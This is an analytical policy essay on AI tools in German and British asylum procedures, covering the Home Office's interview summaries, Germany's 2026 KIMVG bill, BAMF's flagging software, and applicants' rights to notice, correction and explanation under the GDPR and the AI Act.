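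A caseworker who reads the interview summary, then the whole transcript, and decides for herself clearly passes this test. One who relies on the summary alone has the authority to reach a different result but lacks the information. The summary omits the neighbour in the pharmacist's story, so she cannot weigh his relevance to the claim. The Home Office's legal position therefore depends on its rule that caseworkers must read all the evidence. If backlogs lead them to skim the transcripts, that position weakens even though the rule has not changed.

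Even so, the pharmacist would struggle to show that the software made the decision. The summary recommends neither acceptance nor refusal, and a caseworker has to form some view of the claim to write a decision. The test of meaningful involvement was designed for programs that produce a result, such as a score or a recommendation, and is less suited to a program that leaves out the fact the result depends on.

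The pharmacist might do better under ordinary administrative law. British courts can overturn a decision if the official failed to consider something important or followed an unfair procedure. She would have to show that the caseworker overlooked the neighbour, but not that a machine had made the decision. If her lawyer knew about the omission in the summary, it would help to explain the mistake.

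In March 2026, Open Rights Group published the legal opinion that found the Home Office's two asylum tools likely to be unlawful. The opinion shows that lawyers see a serious case, but it does not bind the Home Office or a court, and its publisher campaigns against the tools. Alsherif and Deen add in their briefing that the Home Office has published neither a data protection assessment nor an equality assessment for either tool. They argue that without an equality assessment, the Home Office cannot show it has met its duty to consider the effects on different groups.

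The Home Office may have carried out assessments without publishing them, which would weaken this argument, since a court would look at what officials actually considered. But the Home Office would need more than the 2024 pilot to defend itself, because the pilot was too small to compare outcomes for every group.

The Home Office answers its critics mainly by saying that its caseworkers may not decide a claim based on the tools alone. According to Alsherif and Deen, it confirmed in reply to a parliamentary question in April 2026 that it had not followed the principles of the AI Playbook, the government's guide for ministries, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. They object that the guide appeared in February 2025, before the Home Office fully introduced either tool. The guide is not legislation, so ignoring it would not in itself make the tools unlawful, but it does weaken the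 claim that the ministry took the usual precautions.

The British test applies more readily to the enforcement tool IPIC than to the summaries, because IPIC recommends an action. If caseworkers accepted 97 per cent of its recommendations to start removing someone from the country, most within a minute and without opening the file, the Home Office would have great difficulty calling their involvement meaningful under the ICO's guidance, even though a person had clicked "accept" each time.

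## Germany's 2026 bill on AI in migration administration

In 2026 the German federal government introduced a bill, the KI-Migrationsverwaltungsgesetz (KIMVG, AI migration administration act). The bill does not specify how long an official must spend on a machine output or how often that output may be wrong. The European and British rules do not specify this either, but Germany could set such standards itself.

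The bill would allow the authorities to develop and train AI on personal data from their files, search closed cases for patterns, and compare an applicant's statements with public data on the internet. The government wants to add these powers to the Asylum Act and, in very similar wording, to the Residence Act, which covers visas and residence permits. The bill does not mention the flagging system, but BAMF could probably use the power to train AI to rebuild it.

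### The bill's progress

The Foreign Office and the interior ministry set out their plans in a paper of key points, *Künstliche Intelligenz in Visumverfahren und Migrationsverwaltung* (AA/BMI, 2026), which lists security first among the benefits. They planned to use AI to detect patterns that point to smugglers or people who abuse visa invitations, and to bring in knowledge that the security authorities do not keep in databases.

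The interior ministry sent a draft to associations on 26 June 2026. Weichert (2026) replied for a German data protection association six days later in *DVD-Stellungnahme zum Referentenentwurf eines KIMVG*. The federal government nevertheless wrote in the explanatory memorandum to the August version that it did not have to involve interest groups, because the law would have no effect outside the administration. This is a strange reason, since BAMF would use the internet comparison on applicants.

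The cabinet approved the bill in late July. Rhein-Zeitung's *Bundeskabinett* (2026) reported this along with an assurance that people would still make the final decision. On 14 August the government sent the bill to the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, as paper 452/26, with comments due by 25 September. The Bundestag's interior committee heard eight experts on 23 November. The Bundestag was still discussing the bill at the end of that month, according to the netzpolitik.org article *Automatisiert ins Risiko*. If parliament passes it, the law takes effect the day after its official publication.

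The government changed the draft between June and August. According to *KI im Asylwesen*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics, the changes tightened the rules on internet comparisons and allowed only BAMF to make them. The August text supports this only for asylum claims, because the planned section 90e of the Residence Act would let every authority that applies that act make such comparisons.

### Training AI on asylum files

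The planned section 7(2a) of the Asylum Act would let authorities use personal data collected for asylum procedures to develop, train and test AI or simpler software. The software must serve the authorities' tasks, and the data must be necessary for developing it. Authorities must protect the data, set a deadline for deleting them and prevent "discriminatory algorithms". They may also use sensitive data, such as an applicant's religion, health or sexual orientation, if they apply the safeguards in the Federal Data Protection Act. The bill excludes biometric data from the other two powers, with an exception for pattern analysis, but does not exclude them from training.

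The German federal government says this training should teach the AI under what conditions BAMF has to decide an asylum claim in a certain way, which statements meet those conditions, and how applicants can prove them. The AI should also learn to recognise connections between countries, people, organisations and earlier decisions. Authorities could develop the system themselves or continue training a model from an outside company.

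BAMF says it trained the flagging system only on anonymised excerpts. Under the bill, it would not have to anonymise data if this was technically impossible, took disproportionate effort or made the results much worse. The government argues that names and dates of birth carry useful information, because a name can reveal someone's region, social background or religion, and a date of birth helps to check whether a life story is plausible.

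In 2023, the government had made almost the opposite argument about the flags. It considered them protected against bias because the models received no details of sex or origin. Both arguments can be reasonable because the tasks differ. A program that looks for descriptions of shootings does not need the speaker's name, while one that checks a biography might. But a program that can infer religion from a name can also learn to treat people differently because of their religion.

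Complete files would have an advantage over excerpts because a model trained on them could learn to connect the young man's statement about the checkpoint with what he said half a page earlier about his school.

However, complete files also contain BAMF's decisions, including the wrong ones. If developers treat every old rejection as correct, the model learns to repeat the mistakes. They could use the final court result instead, but that would not correct wrong rejections that nobody challenged. MiGAZIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz in Asylverfahren* (2026) reported that experts at the hearing warned of this repetition of past errors and of machines revealing intimate information.

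More than 30 organisations also warned that outsiders might later extract training data from the systems, according to netzpolitik.org's *Dutzende Organisationen warnen vor KI bei Migrationsverfahren*. The risk depends on the type of model. An attacker can extract little from a model that only classifies passages as relevant or irrelevant, but a model that writes text may reproduce parts of an applicant's story, especially if its training data included names and unusual details.

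### Searching closed cases for patterns

The planned section 7a would let authorities use software to analyse how closed asylum procedures went and how officials decided them. The government calls this "Verfahrensmonitoring" (procedure monitoring). The software could link people, groups, organisations and objects across files and databases, sort important findings from unimportant ones, and produce statistics. Authorities could use the analysis only for general insights that improve or speed up later procedures.

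The German government wants to answer questions such as whether BAMF rejects people with certain characteristics especially often, whether people with certain names usually come from a certain region, and which factors most influence whether officials believe an applicant's reasons for fleeing. It says it cannot limit the analysis to particular kinds of data, because the authorities want to find patterns they do not yet know about.

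Some of this could benefit applicants. The analysis could reveal whether two branch offices decide similar claims very differently. BAMF could also compare how often claims succeed with and without a flag, which would give a first indication of whether flags influence protection decisions. People with flagged records may have different claims, so officials would still have to read the records to find out why the results differed. The bill would allow this comparison but not require it.

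The government also proposes a more direct use of the findings, writing that they should influence how intensively officials examine future claims. taz's *KI soll indirekt in Asylverfahren mitentscheiden* interprets this to mean that officials would check some groups only superficially and others especially closely.

### Comparing statements with the internet

The planned section 7b would let BAMF compare an applicant's statement with public personal data on the internet if the statement matters for the decision, there are founded doubts about it, and the comparison is necessary to resolve them. Public data include social media posts that anyone can read, even if they first have to register or pay. BAMF would not be allowed to use private messages or posts meant for a closed group. The software would have to start from a search term connected with the case and could not simply look for statistical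 oddities.

taz reported that BAMF would mainly compare photos. The bill rules this out for these comparisons by excluding biometric data. It does allow a comparison of names, places, jobs and documents, which can also lead to confusion. A search for a common name may produce several people, and someone hiding from a militia may have posted a false place of residence for safety.

BAMF must delete the data as soon as it no longer needs them and may not use them for any other purpose. This could conflict with its duty to report security matters. Suppose BAMF doubts that the farmer from eastern Syria lived where he says he did, and the search finds a public post in which he praises an armed group. As section 7b is worded, BAMF could use the post to check his claim but not to make a security report, even if the intelligence statutes required one. The bill does not settle which rule takes priority.

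The post could still reach the security agencies indirectly. If an officer asks the farmer about it in a second hearing, his answer becomes part of that hearing's record. The flagging system then scans the record, and the officer can propose a report based on the farmer's answer.

### From an old pattern to a new doubt

The German federal government lists reasons for well-founded doubts, including contradictions, unusual stamps and a dialect that does not fit the claimed region. A wrong result from the dialect software could therefore lead to an internet comparison. Another listed reason is that documents or statements from a certain place often turned out to be false in past procedures, which connects the pattern analysis with the internet comparison.

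An invented example shows how this could go wrong. BAMF has 1,000 birth certificates from each of two towns, and 50 from each town are forged. Officers have always examined those from the first town closely and found 40 of the forgeries, but have only glanced at those from the second and found 10. From these closed files, the software calculates that forgery is four times as common in the first town, although the true rates are the same. If officers now check papers from that town even more closely, the next analysis will seem to confirm the pattern.

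A teacher from the first town then applies for asylum with a genuine certificate. Although 95 per cent of the certificates from her town are genuine, the officer doubts hers because of the pattern and starts an internet comparison, which finds a woman with the same name who works at a school in another country. The officer has to assess this result personally, but already suspects the teacher. The officer may ask more questions, and the teacher may get one wrong.

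The computer scientist Alexander Steen, one of the experts at the hearing, described a similar case in taz's *So verlässlich, wie zufällig Leute auf der Straße zu fragen*. He said that if AI links a group of people with forged documents, the next applicant from that group immediately comes under suspicion, and officials may no longer examine the claim objectively. He added that such a correlation does not give a probability for an individual. This is slightly overstated, because a correct forgery rate gives some reason to look at a document. But it is weak evidence about one person, and the rate in the example was also wrong.

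Section 7b requires factual indications about the particular statement, so a court might decide that a pattern alone is not enough to make doubts founded. The government's memorandum is not binding, but courts often use such explanations to interpret a law, so BAMF could cite it to defend a comparison that began with a pattern alone.

### What the profiling ban prevents

Authorities may not use the results of the pattern analysis for profiling, which the GDPR defines as a form of automated processing. BAMF could not, for example, let software combine the teacher's name, age and home town with the patterns and calculate a 70 per cent risk that she is lying.

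The ban probably does not stop BAMF from sending its officers a note that certificates from the first town are often forged. An officer who reads the note and applies it to the teacher is not carrying out automated processing, but the teacher still comes under suspicion.

The outcome is less clear if software displays the note whenever a file contains the town's name. BAMF could argue that the software only recognises a type of document, much as the flagging system recognises a key term. The teacher could reply that the software automatically casts doubt on her reliability. The result might depend on whether the note concerned only the certificate or marked her whole claim for closer examination.

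The ban also does not cover systems that BAMF develops under the training power, although the government wants those systems to learn connections between applicants' characteristics and earlier decisions. BAMF would probably rely on section 7(1), which gives it a general power to process data, to use such a system in real cases, within the limits of the GDPR and the AI Act.

The government has its own reason to avoid profiling, which would rule out the AI Act's exception from the high-risk rules. In the memorandum, it uses one of the exception's conditions to describe the pattern analysis as software that detects deviations from earlier decisions without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment. This description fits an analysis of how officials decided in the past, but less well if the findings determine how closely officials examine the next claim.

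### What the bill requires of officials

On the bill's first page, the German government states that staff remain fully responsible for examining and deciding each case. It adds that automated procedures neither replace the legal assessment nor have a binding effect on decisions. But this page is not part of the law. The table compares the government's explanations with the provisions that authorities would have to follow in asylum cases.

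| Subject | Explanation | Binding text |
|---|---|---|
| Human decision | Staff examine and decide every claim | BAMF must manually assess the results of internet comparisons |
| Review time | No standard | No standard |
| Reasons | Full documentation makes comparisons traceable | BAMF must record the comparison, its result and the deletion, but not why an officer trusted the result |
| Training of staff | Staff should understand the software and its limits | Staff who run the pattern analysis or the comparison need special training |
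| Errors | Developers test performance and check for bias | Authorities must prevent discriminatory algorithms, but the bill sets no error limit and no test method |
| Notice to applicants | The powers guarantee high standards of transparency | No duty to tell applicants that software was used |

Paragraphs 3 and 4 of section 7a deal with discriminatory algorithms and the most private areas of life. Neither mentions a human decision, although the government also writes that they ensure human responsibility for decisions. The pattern analysis is therefore not subject to a manual assessment requirement like the one in section 7b.

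Even that requirement leaves unclear how thorough the officer's check must be. An officer might look at the namesake's profile for 20 seconds and note that she has checked it. A court could find that too short, because the government expects a qualified professional examination, but the officer would not know this from the law. The training rule covers the staff who run the pattern analysis, but not a case officer who only receives its findings and is more likely to misapply them.

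The rule against discriminatory algorithms also appears in some German police laws. *Automatisiert ins Risiko* quotes Lena Rohrbach of Amnesty International, who considers the rule too abstract to guide officials. Two developers could both claim to follow it, even if one compared error rates for different nationalities and the other merely deleted the nationality field. The GDPR and eventually the AI Act add further duties, but the bill does not turn them into instructions for an asylum office.

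### The dispute over the bill

The German government justifies the bill by pointing to rising numbers of applications, complicated rules and inconsistent decisions. It says it cannot hire more staff because of the budget and a shortage of skilled workers. The claim of rising numbers is weak for asylum, where applications fell by a third in 2025. Visa and residence applications may have followed a different trend. The backlog is a better argument. Priebe and Känner (2026), in *Lieber schlecht als recht*, accept that resources are short but object that the bill does not provide the legally secure framework the government promises.

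At the hearing, according to the Bundestag, Joscha Rasch of Hesse's interior ministry argued that the gain in legally sound decisions from AI would be much greater than the danger of officials carelessly following its suggestions. Nobody has measured either the gain or the danger at BAMF. Rasch also assumed that AI will make suggestions, which goes further than the government's assurance that the systems only support staff.

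Steen told the committee that neither human responsibility nor clear explanations from the AI would be enough to stop people adopting its mistakes. He wanted BAMF to check three things before using internet information against an applicant: where it comes from, whether it concerns the right person and what it proves. In the teacher's case, the second check would probably have revealed the namesake. *Dutzende Organisationen warnen vor KI bei Migrationsverfahren* cites Arian Henning of the Max Planck Institute, who warned that the human could become a fig leaf for the machine.

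The experts also disagreed about how wide the powers are. The law professor Matthias Friebe considered the uses limited and the conditions for internet searches quite strict, and called the bill only a first step. Eric Töpfer of the German Institute for Human Rights objected that it was unclear which authorities could use the powers, and that they could process almost all the data in a file for almost unlimited purposes. Friebe's description fits the bill's rules on internet comparison, which require a doubt about a particular statement, while Töpfer's criticism applies better to those on training and pattern analysis.

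Some critics saw uses for AI. Yana Gospodinova of Caritas thought specialised systems could help officials check legal entitlements and keep up with new court judgments, provided the law set clear requirements for developing, updating and testing the systems. Andree Pruin, speaking for the associations of German towns and districts, wanted the federal and state governments to provide shared applications instead of leaving each authority to find its own. Shared software would be easier to test thoroughly, but a mistake in it would affect every office that used it.

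According to *Automatisiert ins Risiko*, Töpfer also pointed out in his written statement that authorities could start using new systems before the AI Act's strict rules apply to them. He called for an independent scientific evaluation and regular reports to the Bundestag. The government plans an evaluation at least every five years after a system goes into operation, based on the migration authorities' own studies and reports by the federal data protection commissioner. The evaluation would examine efficiency, data protection and discrimination, but the plan does not mention how often officials accept wrong results. If BAMF started using a system in 2027, the first evaluation might not appear until 2032.

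## What applicants are told and what they can contest

A case officer and the central security unit can both accept a wrong flag because they work from the same German record. The applicant knows what he or she meant to say and could catch mistakes that officials cannot see in that record. But in 2023 the German government said that BAMF did not tell applicants about the software, which makes it hard for them to dispute a flag.

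### Mistakes that only the applicant can recognise

Suppose the young man whom a militia took from his school says in the hearing that the militia "put" him at the checkpoint. The interpreter translates this as "I was in charge of the checkpoint". The software flags the sentence, and the officer proposes a report about a militia commander. The central security unit finds nothing wrong, because the German sentence is clear and plausible. The young man would notice the mistake as soon as someone read the sentence back to him in his own language.

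Applicants have information that a second official lacks, so showing them the passages could catch mistakes that officials miss. As an invented example, suppose 100 proposals contained mistakes of this kind. The officers might notice ten and the central security unit five more, so 85 would leave BAMF. If the applicants then saw the passages and recognised 60 per cent of the remaining mistakes, that number would fall to 34.

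Applicants can also have a reason to lie. A man who did command a checkpoint could blame the interpreter for the sentence that says so. BAMF can check his claim, because since June 2026 it has had an audio recording, and another interpreter could listen to the sentence in a few minutes.

A better objection is that asking the applicant could warn a suspect. If the pharmacist learned that the police were interested in her former neighbour, she might tell her cousin, and the neighbour might hear of it. An officer can often avoid this by asking who gave the orders at the checkpoint without mentioning a report, since the answer may also matter for the asylum claim.

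### What applicants learn about the software

BAMF (2021) acknowledged in a paper on data management that asylum seekers have a right to be told how it collects, stores and processes their data, and that they can request access, correction and deletion. *Data protection rights for refugees and asylum seekers* (2023), a flyer from Germany's federal data protection commissioner (BfDI), likewise describes an official duty to explain who collects which data and for what purpose.

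What BAMF explains to applicants depends on the software. According to the Bundesregierung, BAMF tells applicants before they give a speech sample what it is for and that the result will go into their file. It also explains the purpose of analysing a phone. For the flagging system, it tells them only that BAMF may pass statements from the hearing to security authorities. This may be because BAMF needs an applicant's cooperation to record a voice or unlock a phone, but can scan a hearing record without it.

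BAMF's *Belehrung für Erstantragsteller über Mitwirkungspflichten und Allgemeine Verfahrenshinweise* (2022), a ten-page notice for new applicants, lists the purposes for which the office processes their data, including examining the claim, keeping the central register of foreigners and arranging voluntary return. The list mentions neither security reports nor software that reads the hearing record. The notice warns applicants that BAMF and the courts may disregard facts they did not mention in the hearing. Applicants therefore have good reason to describe every encounter with an armed group, but they do not know that a program will search for such descriptions.

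The government's March 2026 answer describes the flagging system again without mentioning notice to applicants, and the 2026 AI bill would not require such notice.

Alsherif and Deen reported in June 2026 that Britain's Home Office does not tell applicants when it uses AI in their cases, and that applicants can neither see nor correct the summaries of their interviews. This removes an easy check, because the pharmacist would see at once that a two-sentence summary left out her former neighbour. She could ask the Home Office for a copy of her personal data, which should include the summary if the Home Office still has it. But she would first have to suspect that a summary existed, and British law lets the Home Office withhold data if disclosure would harm immigration control.

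### Correcting the record

The right to comment on the hearing record before the asylum decision is an applicant's best chance to correct an interpreter's mistake. The young man should use it even if he knows nothing about flags. If he corrects the sentence while the interpreter is translating the record back to him during the hearing, the wrong version may never reach the software.

If the applicant notices the mistake a week later, his correction may come too late. The deadline for comments depends on the asylum decision, not on the security report. The government has not said that BAMF waits for comments before it sends a report, nor has it said whether a later correction automatically reaches the central security unit.

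Applicants are also likely to focus on what matters for their claim. The pharmacist will probably correct the date of her arrest, but she may not care whether, in the record, her neighbour "gave the orders" or "passed on the orders". The wording could decide whether the police treat him as a commander. She would read the sentence more carefully if she knew the police might receive it.

Correcting the record does not by itself correct a report that BAMF has already sent. The GDPR provides a partial remedy. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and Article 19 requires an authority to tell everyone who received the data from it about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If BAMF corrects "I was in charge", it should tell the BKA. BAMF could object that the record accurately reproduces what the interpreter said, but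 the report would still be wrong about what the young man had done. These rights may not cover reports to the intelligence services, because such reports could fall outside the GDPR.

According to Stübinger, people cannot directly challenge errors in the form used in the new screening procedure, but they receive a copy and can have their objections noted in it. The government does not mention giving applicants a copy of a security report.

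### Where a mistaken report can lead

The report about the young man may have no consequences. The BKA might find it too vague, or an investigator might ask him about it and learn that he was fifteen. But if an agency stores the report, it can affect him in several ways.

In the asylum claim, BAMF may examine whether the young man took part in crimes that exclude him from protection. If it refuses protection for this reason, it has to explain its finding in writing. He would then read that he had commanded a checkpoint, and his lawyer could ask the court to listen to the recording. If a routine security check returned a concern based on the stored report, the officer might become suspicious without mentioning it in the decision, and that would be harder to challenge.

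A security concern can also affect an applicant while he waits for a decision. Stübinger notes that an applicant who endangers national security can lose the right to remain during the procedure, although Germany still must not return anyone to persecution. Bezirksregierung Arnsberg's *Was Sie über die Verordnung über Asyl- und Migrationsmanagement wissen müssen*, an official brochure about the procedure for deciding which European state handles a claim, lists being a security risk as a possible reason for detention.

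If BAMF grants protection, the mistake may be even harder to find. The young man has no refusal to challenge and no reason to ask for his file. Years later he may apply for German citizenship, and the citizenship office will ask the domestic intelligence service about him. BAMF must delete the asylum file within ten years of the end of the procedure, so by then it may already have deleted the file, and perhaps with it the recording that could clear him. The agencies' copies have their own deletion rules.

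The most serious measures are rare. The German government counted 22 people who received surveillance orders between 2022 and January 2026 after a working group of the joint counter-terrorism centre had dealt with their cases. Such orders can require someone to report regularly to the police. Six people in the group's cases received special deportation orders for dangerous foreigners. BAMF leads this working group, but the government did not say whether any of these cases began with a hearing. BAMF made more than 21,000 transmissions to the four federal agencies from 2022 to 2025. Even if all 28 cases began with a hearing, that would be about one case for every 750 transmissions. The comparison is rough because a person can appear in several transmissions and the register deletes some expired orders.

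BAMF says it does not send security information to foreign authorities, which matters to applicants with relatives in their home country. But the statement covers only BAMF and does not rule out that a German intelligence service passes on what it has received.

The applicant and a court can see different parts of this process:

| Item | Applicant | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing record | Receives it before the decision | Can read it and use the audio recording |
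| Flag and officer's rating | Receives no notice | Could request them, but it is unclear whether BAMF keeps them in the asylum file |
| Report to the BKA | Can ask BAMF about it, which may refuse | Could request it if it matters to the case |
| Report to an intelligence service | Learns of it from BAMF only if the service agrees | May not receive it if the government claims secrecy |
| Refusal of protection | Receives written reasons | Can review the reasons and the evidence |

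When a German ministry refuses to give files to an administrative court, a special panel of judges can examine them in secret and decide whether the refusal is lawful. If the panel upholds the refusal, the judges deciding the asylum case do not see the files. In *GM* (2022), a case about a Syrian in Hungary who had lost his refugee status on security grounds, the EU Court of Justice held that the person must at least be able to learn the substance of the information behind such a decision. This would help the young man if BAMF refused protection because of a secret report, but not help him discover a report that BAMF never used in its decision.

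### Access to data and to the logic involved

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can ask BAMF which of their data it holds and who has received them. The young man could therefore ask for his flags, the officer's ratings and any reports. But the German Federal Data Protection Act allows BAMF to disclose transfers to the BfV, BND or MAD only with the consent of the service concerned. The act does not require the BKA's consent for transfers to it, though BAMF can still refuse to answer if answering would endanger public security.

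After a refusal, he can ask the federal data protection commissioner to obtain the information and check it for him, unless the responsible ministry decides that even this would endanger security. He can also ask the BfV directly, but it has to answer only if he points to a specific matter and explains his interest, which is difficult if he does not know what it has received. It does not have to tell him where the information came from.

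A separate right concerns how a program reached its result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held in 2025 that the customer could demand an understandable explanation of how the credit agency had used the data to reach this particular result. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the outcome could be. If the agency claimed that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which would weigh the competing interests.

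BAMF could easily provide such an explanation for a flag. Its staff could replace "I was in charge of the checkpoint" with "they put me at the checkpoint" and run the model again. If the value fell from 0.75 to 0.30, they could tell the young man that the wrong translation had caused the flag. If it stayed above the threshold, he would know that the word "checkpoint" and the rest of the passage were enough to trigger the flag.

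An applicant probably cannot demand an explanation of the software, because the right to know the logic applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and two officials approve each report. The better the government can show that its officials really decide, the weaker the applicant's claim to an explanation. In a paper on AI in asylum procedures, Collado Lopez argues that the right to an effective remedy therefore requires, beyond a formal right of appeal, that applicants can understand and contest the evidence against them and that courts can check it. This argument is strong if a flag contributed to a refusal, but weaker if the flag led only to a report that the asylum decision does not rely on.

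Applicants' ability to contest a measure depends heavily on knowing about it, as BAMF's phone analysis illustrates. Applicants have to hand over their phones, so they know what to contest. In February 2023 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that BAMF had acted unlawfully in one such case, and BAMF rewrote its internal instructions. Lawyers must now check beforehand whether extracting a phone's data is necessary and proportionate.

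A complaint to the data protection commissioner can take much longer. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2021) supported one that called for a ban on the phone analysis. In June 2025 a Berlin law firm, Kanzlei für Aufenthaltsrecht, Jentsch Rechtsanwälte (2025), was again asking the commissioner for one.

### Notice and explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act would improve the applicant's position if the flagging system counts as high-risk. Article 26 obliges authorities to tell people when they use a listed high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. BAMF would then have to mention the software in its notice to applicants.

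Article 86 adds a right to an explanation after the decision. It applies when a decision is based on the output of a listed high-risk system, has legal or similarly significant effects, and is one the person believes harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, Article 86 applies even if the decision was not fully automated, so the two officials' approval would not defeat the young man's request.

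To get an explanation under Article 86, the applicant would have to show that a decision about him was based on the flag, and national or EU law can restrict this right. The transitional rule for existing public systems probably also prevents him from relying on Article 86 against the flagging system until August 2030. If BAMF successfully claims the exception for preparatory tasks, the articles on notice and explanation will never require either one.

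Lawyers cannot look up BAMF's position in the EU register, because only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read the section for asylum systems, as Völkerrechtsblog explains. The AI Act also keeps asylum systems' instructions for use, which must state a system's accuracy, out of the register. Even the authorities would therefore learn little about wrong flags from an entry.

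Britain has a public register of algorithms that government bodies use, but according to Alsherif and Deen, neither of the Home Office's asylum tools appears in it. A register entry cannot show whether software affected a particular person, but a lawyer could use it to learn which tools exist and what to ask for in a client's file.

### What security can justify keeping secret

In March 2026 the German government put some of its answers in an annex that only members of parliament can read, arguing that publishing them could harm the security and work of the authorities. For example, it said details about the BND's interviews with refugees could reveal the service's methods and capabilities. It refused to say, even in classified form, which agencies have liaison officers at BAMF.

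The same argument could justify keeping the dictionaries secret, because a smuggler who knew the key terms could tell his customers which words to avoid. It could also justify withholding a report about a suspect while the police are investigating. But it does not explain why BAMF cannot tell every applicant that software reads the record. The government has already published this fact, and a general notice would not reveal whether the software had flagged anyone.

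BAMF already warns applicants that security authorities may receive their statements. That is probably more frightening than the software, so BAMF probably has little reason to worry that a notice about the software would make applicants afraid to talk about armed groups. BAMF could add that reports also cover victims and witnesses, and that applicants should check names, dates and roles in the record carefully.

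Error rates are a harder case, although the government has never called them secret. If BAMF began to record them, publishing a separate rate for each reporting criterion could reveal a weakness. A foreign intelligence service might find it useful to know, for example, that the software misses 60 per cent of passages about espionage. Nobody could work out which words to use or avoid from an overall rate, such as a miss rate of 28 per cent.

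BAMF could publish overall rates of wrong flags and missed passages, and give the figures for each criterion to the data protection commissioner and members of parliament in a classified annex. The government has already published details that would be more useful for evading the software than the overall rates, such as the length of the excerpts around key terms. It also publishes recognition rates for the dialect software, although applicants might try to exploit that software's weaknesses too.
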